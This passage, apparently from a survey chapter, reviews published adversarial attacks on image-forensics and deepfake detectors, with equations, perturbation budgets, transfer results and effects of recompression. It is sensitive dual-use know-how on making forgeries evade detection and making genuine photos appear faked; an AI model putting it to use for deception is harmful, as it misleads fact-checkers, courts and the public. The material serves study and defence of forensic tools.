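Methods like these were usually made for one kind of test, such as JPEG detection, and they required someone to understand the trace first. Understanding the trace became harder when forensic researchers began to combine hundreds of measurements and use a classifier to weigh them. To compute the widely used SPAM features, researchers filter out the visible content of the picture and count how often each combination of four neighbouring values occurs in the fine residue that remains. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, then uses these counts to separate untouched images from manipulated ones.

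Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors*, describe how attackers approached such a system. Let $X^0$ be the manipulated image, $f(X)$ the features of an image $X$, and $f^{prist}$ the features of the untouched original. The attacker looks for

$$\hat X = \arg\min_X \; \psi\big(f(X), f^{prist}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi(X, X^0) < T$$

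where $\psi$ measures the distance between features, $\phi$ the distance between images, and $T$ is the most distortion the attacker will accept. In other words, the picture should stay as it is while its statistics return to those of the original. This works without knowing the classifier, but it is slow because the attacker has to recompute the features after every small change.

An attacker who does know the classifier can stop as soon as the image's features cross its decision boundary. This takes far less work, but a different detector may still flag an image that has only just crossed the first one's boundary.

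### Attacks on manipulation detectors

Neural networks removed the slow step because an attacker can compute the gradient of the whole detector at once. Gragnaniello and colleagues measured how much this helped attackers. They took 200 images from each of nine cameras and phones, cut each image into 192 overlapping patches of 128 × 128 pixels, and manipulated the patches in four ways: blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood) and resizing. Each manipulation had a strong version that is easy to detect and a weak one that is harder to detect. They used patches from six devices for training and patches from the other three for testing.

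The experiments covered the SPAM system and three neural networks. Bayar2016 is a small network whose first layer predicts each pixel from its neighbours and passes on only the prediction error, so the network analyses fine structure instead of image content. Cozzolino2017 reproduces the SPAM features as a network and then improves them by further training. Xception is a general-purpose network with 42 layers.

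The attack was a single step of the fast gradient sign method, limited to changing each pixel value by one brightness level. Image files store whole levels, so this is the smallest change to a pixel value that survives saving. The table gives the percentage of manipulated patches that each network detected before and after an attack computed on that network.

| Manipulation | Bayar2016 | Cozzolino2017 | Xception |
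|---|---|---|---|
| Strong blurring | 100.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 32.2 | 99.9 → 0.0 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 99.7 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 0.4 |
| Median filter, 7 × 7 | 99.9 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 88.2 | 100.0 → 0.0 |
| Enlarging by 50 per cent | 99.9 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 18.9 | 99.1 → 0.0 |
| Slight blurring | 97.9 → 0.0 | 99.1 → 15.7 | 88.1 → 0.0 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 90.2 → 0.0 | 94.8 → 0.0 | 90.4 → 18.0 |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 99.9 → 0.0 | 99.9 → 6.4 | 99.5 → 7.5 |
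| Enlarging by 1 per cent | 99.6 → 0.0 | 99.7 → 13.9 | 98.2 → 0.0 |

Cozzolino2017 has the best results of the three, but they may overstate its robustness. When Gragnaniello and colleagues gave the strongly blurred patches from its column to the other three detectors, each of them also detected between 32 and 33 per cent. Such similar rates across four different detectors would be unlikely if all the patches contained adversarial noise. The attack most likely added none to about a third of them, perhaps because Cozzolino2017's confidence was so high that the gradient vanished. An attack with a loss function that avoids this problem might well have lowered these figures too.

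Noise computed on one network often fooled the others. When the manipulation was strong JPEG compression, patches with noise computed against Bayar2016 evaded the SPAM system and Cozzolino2017 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But when it was a 7 × 7 median filter, both systems still detected more than 99 per cent of the patches. Gragnaniello and colleagues concluded that, at least in such cases, the noise exploits a weakness of one detector without restoring what the filter had destroyed.

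Gragnaniello and colleagues therefore also tried a generative network that restores filtered images. It is trained to fool a second network, the discriminator, while keeping its output close to the original picture. With its original discriminator, it worked only on the weak filter, and Xception still caught more than 90 per cent of the results. After they replaced the discriminator with a deeper one, every detector caught fewer than half of the restored patches for each filter. The method follows the older idea of returning an image's statistics to normal, but does the slow computation in advance, when the network is trained.

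The experiment covers small patches and global operations, and Gragnaniello and colleagues did not recompress the images after the attack. They called it a proof of concept and named resizing and compression on social networks as the obvious next test. The results also don't show whether the attack would work on a spliced photograph, where an analyst may look for differences between regions instead of a trace that covers the whole picture.

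### Carlini and Farid's attacks on a fake-image detector

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector that had seemed unusually dependable at identifying wholly generated images. Sheng-Yu Wang and co-workers had trained it, using the common 50-layer architecture ResNet-50, on 720,000 images, half real and half from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). Although its training fakes came from only one generator, it also recognised fakes from ten others. Its AUC on the developers' published dataset was about 0.97 and stayed above 0.94 after blurring and JPEG compression.

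Carlini and Farid drew 10,000 fakes of 224 × 224 pixels from that dataset. They first asked how small a change could be and still make a fake pass. If $f(x)$ is the detector's score, which is higher for fakes, the attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2 + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and $c$ sets the weight given to fooling the detector relative to keeping the change small. The perturbation fails if $c$ is too small and fools the detector by more than necessary if $c$ is too large. Carlini and Farid found the right value for each image by repeatedly halving the interval in which it had to lie.

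With the threshold set for 5 per cent false positives, a change of 0.02 in this norm cut the share of fakes caught to 50 per cent, and a change of 0.1 cut it to 0.1 per cent. Reducing an ImageNet classifier of the same architecture to chance took a change more than 16 times larger. (Their discussion puts the ratio at roughly ten, so the exact factor is uncertain.)

Saving the image in an ordinary file removes changes this small. A total change of 0.1, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, moves each value by about 0.00026, or 0.07 of a brightness level. An 8-bit PNG file can store 120 or 121 but not 120.07, so saving rounds nearly every value back to its original level. A forger therefore could not use the first attack, although it does show how fragile the detector is.

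To make the attack practical, Carlini and Farid allowed changes of one full level and minimised the number of pixels changed instead. Their program found an attack, reset the pixels that had moved least, barred them from changing again, and repeated this until it could not shrink the set. Changing the lowest bit of 1 per cent of the pixels got half the fakes accepted. Changing 2 per cent, about a thousand pixels, got 71.3 per cent of the fakes accepted, and changing 4 per cent raised this to 89.7 per cent. Nearly all the fakes passed with fewer than 11 per cent of their pixels changed. The altered images still fooled the detector after being saved as PNGs, and could do so even as compressed JPEGs.

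The reverse attack, which makes a real photograph look fake, was harder. Getting half the real images rejected meant changing just under 7 per cent of the pixels, seven times as many as the attack in the other direction. Each pixel still changed by only one brightness level, so someone who wanted to discredit an authentic picture could easily hide the change.

A forger can also set a limit on the changes in advance and push the score down as far as that limit allows. When Carlini and Farid let this attack change the lowest bit of 40 per cent of the pixels, the AUC fell from 0.966 to 0.27, and it fell to 0.0005 when the attack could change that bit in every pixel.

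Both methods compute a new perturbation for every image. Carlini and Farid's method took less than a tenth of a second per image, but a forger might prefer a perturbation that can be reused. Carlini and Farid therefore trained a single noisy square of 24 × 24 pixels on 5,000 images and pasted it onto others. The square covers about 1 per cent of the picture and reduced the AUC to 0.085. A person would see it, so it suits an attack on automatic screening in which nobody looks at the pictures that pass.

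Carlini and Farid's last white-box attack manipulates an input to the generator StyleGAN, which builds a face from one input that controls broad attributes, such as pose and hair length, and another that controls fine detail, such as freckles. They searched for one setting of the fine-detail input that would make the detector classify the face as real, whatever the other input was. The detector's AUC on StyleGAN images fell from 0.99 to 0.17, and the faces looked as realistic as before. A perturbation budget doesn't apply to this attack because there is no original image to compare the result with, so a viewer can only judge whether the face looks real.

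The attack also worked on a detector released by Frank and co-workers, which looks for regular patterns that GANs leave in an image's spatial frequencies and identifies which generator made the image. Changing the lowest bit of half the pixels reduced its detection of ProGAN images from 99 per cent to zero, even though Carlini and Farid counted an attack as successful only if the detector labelled the image as real, not if it named the wrong generator.

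The 16-fold gap to ImageNet seems to support the idea that a detector tuned to faint traces is easier to fool than one tuned to visible objects, but a flaw in the training data could also explain part of the gap. When Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations for 2,000 StyleGAN images, they saw a regular pattern aligned with the 8 × 8 grid of JPEG compression. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that the training data contained a compression artefact. A network can learn such an artefact if, for instance, the real and fake images were compressed differently. If this detector learned one, some of its fragility came from the dataset, and a detector trained on cleaner data would take a somewhat larger change to fool.

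These numbers are also dated because modern fakes mostly come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that detectors built for GAN images work poorly on diffusion images, which lack the GAN artefacts. Newer detectors use other cues. DIRE, for example, measures how well a diffusion model can reconstruct a picture, on the theory that such models reproduce generated images more faithfully than photographs. Others use the features of large pretrained vision-language models. The attacks in this section apply to any detector whose gradients an attacker can compute, but the AUCs and pixel counts from 2020 may not hold for these newer designs.

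### Keeping the change invisible

A forged picture usually has to convince people as well as software. *Making Generated Images Hard To Spot* (2021) counts an anti-forensic attack as successful only if it fools the detector and keeps visual quality high. Keeping the perturbation's norm small does not guarantee that quality, because the same change can be invisible in grass or gravel and visible on a cheek.

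*Perception Matters* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem on generated faces, whose skin and backgrounds are mostly smooth. Attacks on photographs often use a budget of 16 brightness levels, which was far too visible on these faces. Even with 5.5 or 6 levels, a viewer who zoomed in could see a texture on the skin.

They traced the trouble to the way gradient attacks treat colour. An image can be described by its red, green and blue values or, equivalently, by one brightness value $Y$ and two colour values, $C_b$ and $C_r$. The brightness is

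$$Y = 0.2568R + 0.5041G + 0.0979B + 16$$

The three weights in the formulas for $C_b$ and $C_r$ add up to zero, so raising red, green and blue by the same amount leaves both colour values unchanged. For example, if all three rise by 5.5 levels, $Y$ rises by 4.7. Ordinary attacks tend to push a pixel's red, green and blue values in the same direction, so the perturbation ends up mainly in brightness, to which human vision is most sensitive.

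Wang and colleagues instead ran the attack directly on $Y$, $C_b$ and $C_r$, with a separate limit on the change to each. In one experiment, they allowed changes of up to 2.5 levels in brightness and 6 in each colour value. The attack took ten gradient steps, and each step also used the direction of earlier steps to avoid getting stuck.

They tested the new attack on 5,000 faces from StyleGAN and 5,000 from its successor StyleGAN2, using six neural detectors and one based on hand-designed colour statistics. The attacker had full access to one neural detector. On the StyleGAN faces, this detector's catch rate fell from 98.6 per cent to zero under the new attack and under both ordinary attacks used for comparison. Fooling the detector was therefore no longer difficult for an attacker with full access, and the methods differed only in how the pictures looked.

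The new attack did better on all three automatic quality measures. One of these, FSIM, compares the visible structure of two images and gives 1 if they are identical. The new attack scored 0.984, while the ordinary ones scored 0.955 and 0.952. At the same FSIM score of 0.984, the ordinary attacks' average success across all seven detectors fell to 49.0 and 46.7 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for the new one. Success means the drop in the percentage of fakes caught. The attacker had no access to six of the seven detectors, so these averages mostly describe transfer.

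Wang and colleagues also had ten volunteers for each dataset compare 50 sets of images. Each set showed the clean image alongside three attacked versions, and the volunteers chose the cleanest attacked version or said that it was hard to tell. They preferred the images from the new attack. Because the volunteers compared attacks with the clean image in view, the study does not measure how often a newsroom editor who sees a single picture would suspect tampering.

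Recompression on a social network could remove more of a perturbation made in colour than of an ordinary one, because JPEG usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness.

As in Carlini and Farid's experiment, real images were harder to attack than fake ones. Wang and colleagues raised the budgets to 4 levels in brightness and 7 in colour, but average success on real faces was only 53.9 per cent. The detector with hand-designed statistics rejected no additional real faces, although it had missed every attacked StyleGAN fake. Wang and colleagues could not explain the difference. In his thesis, Wang extended the approach to ordinary image classifiers, replacing the usual distortion norm with models of human perception.

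An attacker can also make a visible change that looks innocent. Hou, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency*, alter the exposure, blur and noise of a fake, all of which occur in ordinary photographs. Their method varies the exposure smoothly across the picture and sets the blur separately for each pixel.

Each of the three changes targets a known statistical difference between GAN images and real ones. Local exposure changes add the fully saturated or very dark areas that some GANs rarely produce. Blur removes the excess detail that GAN images often contain at the highest frequencies, and noise covers the regular patterns in their frequency spectrum.

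Hou and colleagues make a set of fakes resemble a set of real images, whereas most attacks push each image just across the detector's boundary. They record the detector's internal features for both sets, then adjust the exposure, blur and noise of the fakes until the features are as similar as possible. They measure similarity with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is small when two sets of samples could have come from the same source. The attacker in Barni and Tondi's game does something close to this, but with a histogram instead of a network's features. Hou and colleagues report that the attack worked on four detectors that analyse pixels and two that analyse frequencies, with and without access to the model. A limit on pixel changes would rule out most of these images, even though a viewer would probably take them for slightly poor photographs.

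### The worst case and the likely one

These experiments test the worst case, so they provide little evidence of how often anyone will attack a detector this way. Carlini and Farid doubted that real forgers would follow the restrictions they had placed on their own attacks. A forger has little reason to compute an invisible perturbation if a cruder method works. Resizing, cropping or recompressing a fake often lowered the detection rate by more than ten percentage points, and these changes require no knowledge of the detector.

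A forger may not need a particular picture. Carlini and Farid give the example of Andrew Walz, a congressional candidate whom a 17-year-old student invented and whose account Twitter verified. His portrait came from a website that generates faces. The detector rated it 87 per cent likely to be fake, and an invisible perturbation changed that to 99 per cent likely to be real. But the student could have looked for a face that passed without any perturbation, since any plausible one would have done. If a detector catches 90 per cent of such faces, a forger who uploads one after another needs ten attempts on average to get one through.

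White-box attacks matter more when the forger can't substitute a different picture, as with a doctored photograph of a particular event or a forged exhibit in a court case. They also matter when anyone can download the detector. In both situations a forger has reason to run the attack, which takes only a tenth of a second per image.

Time can favour the fact-checker, because the forger has to commit to a file when publishing it, while the fact-checker can examine it years later with a detector that did not exist at the time. The forger cannot compute the gradients of a future detector. Carlini and Farid accept this argument for archives but not for social media, where a post has most of its effect within hours. They also warn that a detector people trust too much could be worse than none, because a fake that passes gains credibility. They still think such detectors are worth having because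 they make a convincing fake more laborious to produce and would have made the student's prank harder.

Carlini and Farid also found that keeping the detector's parameters secret did not protect it. They trained their own detector, a smaller ResNet-18 with a simpler training procedure, which reached an AUC of only 0.85 compared with the target's 0.96. They computed one-level perturbations on it and gave the resulting images to the target unchanged. The target's AUC fell to 0.22, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This was the weakest of their attacks, but it required only a rough idea of how the target had been built.

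## Experiments on forensic detectors without access to the model

### Querying the target or borrowing another model

An attacker who lacks a detector's parameters can't compute its gradients, but may be able to estimate them. Suppose a website returns a score $f(x)$ for any image $x$ that a visitor uploads. The attacker raises one pixel value, $x_i$, by a small amount $h$, uploads the image again and compares the scores:

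$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so ten steps of PGD would take about 1.5 million uploads. Practical attacks change many values at once in random directions and need far fewer uploads. If the website returns only "real" or "fake", the attacker can start from a heavily altered version that passes and move it back towards the intended picture in small steps, checking each time that it still passes.

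A transfer attack needs no uploads. In *Attacking Image Splicing Detection and Localization Algorithms Using Synthetic Traces*, Fang and Stamm (2022) call this a *zero-knowledge* attack to distinguish it from attacks that can query the target.

Transfer attacks are more practical against forensic detectors than query attacks. A forger seldom knows which tools a fact-checker or a court's expert will use, and some of those tools are open only to approved users. A service can also limit or record queries, and thousands of nearly identical uploads would stand out. Access to a detector still helps, since a forger can make several versions by transfer, test them and publish one that passes. If each version had an independent 50 per cent chance of passing, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one of five would pass. Versions of the same picture probably tend to fail together, so the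 real figure would be lower.

### Weak transfer between early forensic networks

In 2019, Mauro Barni and co-workers tested whether attacks transfer between forensic networks, using surrogates that differed from the target in architecture or training data. Zhao, Chen and Stamm (2021) report in *A Transferable Anti-Forensic Attack on Forensic CNNs Using A Generative Adversarial Network* that attacks had difficulty transferring under either mismatch. They add that an attack could fail even when only the list of classes differed. For example, an image that fools a network trained to answer "unaltered" or "manipulated" might not fool a network with the same architecture trained to name the manipulation.

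Other results from that period were mixed on how well keeping a detector secret would protect it. Gragnaniello and colleagues' perturbations transferred almost perfectly for strong JPEG compression and hardly at all for a wide median filter. Carlini and Farid defeated their target using a surrogate they had built themselves.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to the position of the decision boundary, which depends on a network's architecture, training data and classes. Many attacks stop soon after an image crosses the surrogate's boundary, but the target's boundary may lie slightly further away.

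### Replacing the forensic traces

Matthew Stamm's group at Drexel University therefore tried to give a manipulated image the traces of an untouched photograph, instead of pushing it just across one boundary. Zhao and colleagues trained a generator $G$, a network that takes in a manipulated image and returns one that looks the same. With $S$ surrogates, training minimises the sum of these penalties:

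$$P + (C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_S) + A$$

The term $P$ is the average pixel difference between the output and the untouched original, so minimising it preserves the picture. Each $C_s$ is small when surrogate $s$ labels the output "unaltered". The term $A$ favours outputs that fool a discriminator trained alongside the generator. The trained generator works on any image without further optimisation.

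The surrogates had different architectures and class lists. An image that fools all of them is more likely to fool a network the attacker has never seen.

Zhao and colleagues used 169,620 photographs from 70 cameras and manipulated them with added noise, blurring or median filtering. They trained the targets on one part of the collection and the surrogates on another, and tested on patches from the remaining tenth. They used six architectures, each in three versions. One version detected whether a patch was manipulated, one identified the manipulation, and one also estimated its strength. Without an attack, the yes-or-no versions were right 99.3 per cent of the time.

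When the attacker had full knowledge of the target, the generator got 98 per cent of manipulated patches labelled "unaltered", averaged over all networks and versions. An earlier attack, MISLGAN, which trains its generator against a single network, reached 90 per cent. When the attacker's training data differed from the target's, MISLGAN's success fell to 45 per cent, in line with Barni's finding. The new attack still reached 90 per cent when its surrogates included other architectures as well as the target's, but only 68 per cent when they all shared the target's architecture.

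When the target had an unknown architecture as well as different training data, the attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time on average. On the yes-or-no task, which is closest to what a newsroom wants to know, the average was 89 per cent. Success varied widely between networks, from 95 per cent against those with the VGG-19 architecture to 44 per cent against those with SRNet. Against the SRNet version that identifies the type of manipulation, it was only 3 per cent. The reported image quality in this test corresponds to a typical change of little more than one brightness level per pixel value, which is far too small to see.

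The mismatch in training data was mild because Zhao and colleagues randomly split photographs from the same 70 cameras. Their attacker also knew which manipulations the target was designed to detect. A forger facing a detector trained on unfamiliar cameras and edits would probably do worse.

### Hiding a splice

An attack on splicing localisation has to make the whole picture consistent. The tools that Fang and Stamm attacked rely on *Siamese networks*, which score how likely two patches are to have come from the same source. EXIF-Net and Forensic Similarity Graph (FSG) compare many pairs of patches across a picture and mark the region that doesn't match the rest. Noiseprint used a Siamese network only during training. In use, it extracts a camera "fingerprint" from the whole picture.

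Ordinary attacks perturb each patch separately, which can create new mismatches between patches. Fang and Stamm found that PGD could spoil the map of the altered region but tended to make random patches look inconsistent, so the detector could still flag the picture as forged.

Their own attack again uses a generator. They first trained it to imitate the traces of one camera model, and then to make any two patches $I_1$ and $I_2$ appear to share a source. For a Siamese network $S$, the second stage minimises

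$$-\log S\big(G(I_1), G(I_2)\big)$$

together with a penalty for visible changes. A generator trained against FSG alone made 99.9 per cent of patch pairs from different cameras pass as a match in FSG. In EXIF-Net it did so for only 15.6 per cent, hardly more than the 13.6 per cent of unattacked pairs that EXIF-Net already got wrong. Fang and Stamm suggest that FSG relies on camera-model traces, whereas EXIF-Net also picks up traces of other settings recorded in the metadata. This fits the theory that attacks transfer best between models that have learned the same features.

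Fang and Stamm then trained the generator against both networks and tested it on Noiseprint, which they had not used in training. They measured localisation with the F1 score, which is 1 when the marked pixels are exactly the altered ones. Noiseprint's score fell from 0.75 to 0.47 on 100 realistic splices, and from 0.81 to 0.69 on a set of simpler splices with larger pasted areas. Its maps became much less reliable on the realistic set but still gave some indication of where the splice was. These scores favour the analyst, because Fang and Stamm chose the best threshold for each picture after the fact.

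Fang and Stamm also used the method in reverse. They changed the traces of one woman in a genuine photograph, and all three tools then marked her as pasted in. Someone could publish such a version and claim that the original had been cleaned up to hide a forgery. They showed the reverse attack with an example and did not measure how often it works.

### RAID: attacking seven detectors at once

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, applied the idea of several surrogates to detectors of wholly generated images. RAID is a public collection of adversarial images for testing new detectors. It starts from 4,800 real images and 19,200 fakes made with four text-to-image models: three versions of Stable Diffusion, and DeepFloyd IF. For every image, PGD looks for a perturbation that raises the average loss of $M = 7$ detectors:

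$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(\theta_m, x+\delta, y)$$

The attack perturbs both real and fake images to push the detector towards the wrong answer. The main set has 72,000 adversarial images at perturbation budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Two other sets of the same size contain images made with other algorithms.

Three of the seven detectors use CLIP, a public image encoder from OpenAI. Two use the ResNet-50 architecture, including the detector by Sheng-Yu Wang and co-workers that Carlini and Farid had attacked. Several of the published detectors did badly on the new fakes before any attack, so Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four of them. Retraining raised the AUC of S.-Y. Wang's detector from 0.46 to 0.99.

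They attacked each detector separately before combining them, and measured how well each attack transferred. The table shows some of the results at 16/255, as the percentage by which the attack reduced the target's AUC. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45, for example, counts as 50 per cent. The detectors are named after their developers.

| Attack computed on | Ojha (CLIP) | Chen (CLIP) | Corvi (ResNet) | S.-Y. Wang (ResNet) |
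|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojha (CLIP) | 100.0 | 95.3 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Chen (CLIP) | 91.6 | 100.0 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Corvi (ResNet) | 9.9 | 7.5 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| S.-Y. Wang (ResNet) | 7.3 | 2.2 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| The six detectors other than the target | 86.5 | 97.6 | 87.0 | 73.5 |

Attacks transferred almost completely within a family, but hardly at all between the CLIP detectors and the ResNets. Shared training data cannot explain this pattern. After retraining, Ojha's detector and both ResNets had learned from the same images, yet attacks barely transferred between Ojha's detector and the ResNets. Chen's CLIP detector had learned from different images, but attacks on it worked very well against Ojha's.

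The last row shows the results of combining several surrogates. The combined attack reduced every AUC in the table by at least 73 per cent, without access to the target detector or knowledge of its family. The most resistant of the seven detectors, which classifies patches of 9 × 9 pixels, lost 54.7 per cent. At 8/255, the reductions for the seven ranged from 48.3 to 93.6 per cent.

These tests leave out one detector at a time, so the surrogates usually still include one similar to the target. Tests on detectors from outside the group of seven are closer to what a forger would face, and their results vary more. At 16/255, the AUC of DDA, a recent detector, fell from 0.93 to 0.34, and that of OmniAID fell from 0.78 to 0.15. The AUC fell less for three others: from 0.89 to 0.67 for DDD, from 0.78 to 0.60 for AIDE and from 0.70 to 0.56 for Effort.

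Eddoubi and colleagues also built four simple classifiers on pretrained image encoders, and these lost only 12.6 to 27.7 per cent. The original seven detectors had lost 9.8 to 15.9 per cent under random noise within the same budgets, so the attack may have done little more than noise would to the most robust of the simple classifiers.

A change of 16 brightness levels can be visible, and Eddoubi and colleagues avoid calling their perturbations imperceptible. They recommend RAID only for showing that a detector is not robust, because one that passes may still be fooled by an attack designed for it.

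### ForgeryEraser: attacking the encoder that detectors share

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a text into a list of the same length. They are trained so that an image and its caption get similar lists. Many developers of forensic detectors take the image encoder, often leave it unchanged, and train a small *head* that uses its output to classify the image as real or fake. This helps the detector recognise fakes from generators that were missing from its training data, but it also means that anyone can download most of the detector.

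Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance*, built an attack on this dependence and called it ForgeryEraser. They wrote short descriptions of authentic photographs, mentioning things like natural film grain, and of fakes, mentioning things like waxy skin. CLIP's text encoder turns these into two sets of reference points, $A_{real}$ and $A_{fake}$. The attack then changes the image to minimise

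$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal S}\left[\,\sum_{a \in A_{real}} \big(1-\cos(z_l, a)\big) + \sum_{a \in A_{fake}} \cos(z_l, a)\right]$$

Here $z_l$ is the image's representation at layer $l$ of the encoder, and $\mathcal S$ contains the last two layers. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. The attack moves the image's representation towards "authentic photograph" and away from "fake". It takes eight gradient steps at a budget of 8/255 and uses neither the detector's head nor any of its outputs. The attacker only has to know whether the picture is wholly generated or locally edited, because the attack uses different descriptions for the two cases.

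Li and colleagues tested six detectors. The table gives the percentage of fakes each one caught and the percentage of real images it accepted, before and after the attack.

| Detector | Fakes caught, no attack | Fakes caught, 4/255 | Fakes caught, 8/255 | Real images accepted, no attack → 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDA, generated images | 99.5 | 47.0 | 26.5 | 95.3 → 99.1 |
| SIDA, edited images | 93.7 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 95.3 → 99.1 |
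| AIDE | 96.5 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 95.1 → 99.4 |
| FakeVLM | 99.3 | 55.6 | 37.6 | 97.3 → 97.5 |
| LEGION | 74.7 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 98.8 → 99.9 |
| Effort | 90.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 67.2 → 95.5 |
| Forensics Adapter | 62.5 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 93.1 → 97.7 |

FakeVLM was the most robust detector, but it still missed more than 60 per cent of the fakes. LEGION detected less than 1 per cent of attacked images on average, whether they came from GANs or diffusion models.

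High accuracy on real images is little evidence that the detectors still work, because a detector that labels every image "real" scores 100 per cent on them. Li and colleagues gave the real images the same treatment as the fakes, which moved them towards "authentic" too. The clearest example is Effort, which wrongly flagged about a third of the real images before the attack but classified most of those correctly afterwards.

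The direction of the push was essential. When Li and colleagues moved an image's representation as far as possible from where it started, Effort caught 91.4 per cent of the fakes, no fewer than before. It caught 12.9 per cent when they used plain labels such as "a real photo" as reference points, and 9.4 per cent when they used the detailed descriptions. Most of the effect could therefore be achieved with plain labels, which anyone could guess.

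SIDA and FakeVLM also produce written explanations for their verdicts, and the attack changed these too. For a generated picture of a clock, SIDA's explanation correctly cited physically impossible reflections before the attack, but described the lighting as accurate afterwards. FakeVLM's explanation for a fake face changed from citing "lifeless eyes" to describing the natural moisture in them. These are selected examples, and Li and colleagues did not count how often such reversals occur. An editor might reasonably give more weight to a verdict that comes with specific reasons, so a false explanation is more harmful than a wrong score alone.

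### How much of the model the attacker holds

Li and colleagues treat the detector as a black box, although they acknowledge that the attacker has full access to the encoder. This fits the narrow definition of a black box, since the attacker lacks the detector's complete parameters and never queries it. But the missing part can be tiny. Ojha's detector in RAID adds one linear classifier to CLIP's 768 output values, with 768 weights and perhaps a constant, while the encoder has hundreds of millions of parameters, all public. "Grey-box" would be a better name for this attack, and its success rates don't measure how well an attacker who knows nothing would do.

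The attacker still has to guess which encoder the target uses. Five of the six detectors use versions of the same CLIP network, and the sixth, AIDE, uses a different network, taken from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Li and colleagues selected detectors built on CLIP or its variants, so the share of exposed detectors among the tools that newsrooms and platforms rely on could be much lower, and outsiders cannot easily check this for closed products.

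AIDE and Effort appear in both studies, and ForgeryEraser degraded both far more than RAID did. At 8/255, RAID's images lowered Effort's AUC from 0.70 to 0.55 and AIDE's from 0.78 to 0.66. An attack aimed at one encoder may well do more damage to the detectors that use it than one that has to work against seven models. The comparison is loose, however, because the studies used different test images and measures, and Effort ran on fully generated pictures in RAID but on manipulated faces in Li and colleagues' test.

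### Removing and forging a generator's fingerprint

Some forensic tools are designed to identify the generator that made an image from traces known as its *fingerprint*. A University of Edinburgh study presented at SaTML 2026, a conference on secure machine learning, tested 14 such methods on images from 12 generators. Attacks designed to remove the fingerprint could succeed more than 80 per cent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the method, and just over half the time without it.

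The study also covered forgery, in which the attacker makes the method attribute an image to a generator that did not produce it. Forgery gives an investigator a false lead, rather than no lead as removal does. If a platform or a court used fingerprints to decide whose system had produced an abusive picture, a forged fingerprint could point to an innocent company, or to a tool that a particular suspect was known to use.

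### What makes an attack transfer

Shared trained weights seem to matter most for whether an attack transfers between detectors. Detectors that add different heads to CLIP share its representation, so an attack on that representation affects them all. In RAID, attacks transfer almost completely between the two ResNets, which shows that a common encoder isn't necessary, at least when the networks have closely related architectures and the same training images.

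Even when MISLGAN's surrogate had exactly the same architecture as the target, different training data halved the attack's success. A shared task also helps little if the surrogate and target have learned different traces, as FSG and EXIF-Net show. Attackers can partly compensate for not knowing the target model by using a varied set of surrogates. Zhao and colleagues and Eddoubi and colleagues both got strong results this way where single surrogates had failed.

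Barni's finding and the later ones are therefore compatible. Transfer was weak between separately trained networks under a simple attack, and it became stronger as attackers combined surrogates and developers began building on the same public encoders. Larger budgets probably also strengthened it. RAID allows changes of up to 16 or even 32 brightness levels, while Zhao and colleagues' generator typically changed a pixel value by about one.

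These results support combining detectors that look for unrelated traces. *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (Nowroozi, Dehghantanha and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example, Google's Assembler, which gave journalists several manipulation detectors and a detector for StyleGAN faces in one tool. A forger would have to fool all of them with a single file, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest this is possible if the forger can train surrogates for each kind of trace.

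### What recompression does to a transfer attack

Most fact-checkers see a picture after a social network has resized and recompressed it. Saving RAID's images as PNG files barely changed the attack's effect, since PNG does not discard detail. JPEG compression at quality 75 weakened the attack by an amount that depended on the detector. At a budget of 8/255, it reduced the attack's damage from 75.3 to 21.4 per cent of the AUC for Ojha's CLIP detector and from 93.6 to 29.1 per cent for Chen's, but only from 53.8 to 47.5 per cent for S.-Y. Wang's ResNet. The compression itself may have caused some of the remaining damage, because Eddoubi and colleagues compared the results with clean images that had not been compressed.

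The attack survived compression better with a larger perturbation budget. At 16/255, it still reduced the performance of the three CLIP detectors by between 45.2 and 67.2 per cent on compressed images. Shrinking the images to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarging them again removed much more of the effect for most detectors, but few platforms would reduce image quality that much.

ForgeryEraser appears to withstand compression better. Li and colleagues report that it stayed about as effective down to JPEG quality 50. They attribute this to a resizing step in the optimisation, which suppresses the fine noise that compression would remove. They tested only four of the six detectors, leaving out AIDE and FakeVLM because these often assigned the same label to every degraded picture, real or fake. That failure would be a serious problem on social media even without an attacker.

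RAID's images had no such protection. A forger could add simulated compression to the attack using expectation over transformation, although Eddoubi and colleagues expect this to make the attack transfer less well. The perturbation is at full strength when a platform runs its detector on the uploaded file, but compression may have removed part of it from the copy a fact-checker downloads later.

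## Experiments on object detectors and trackers in recorded footage

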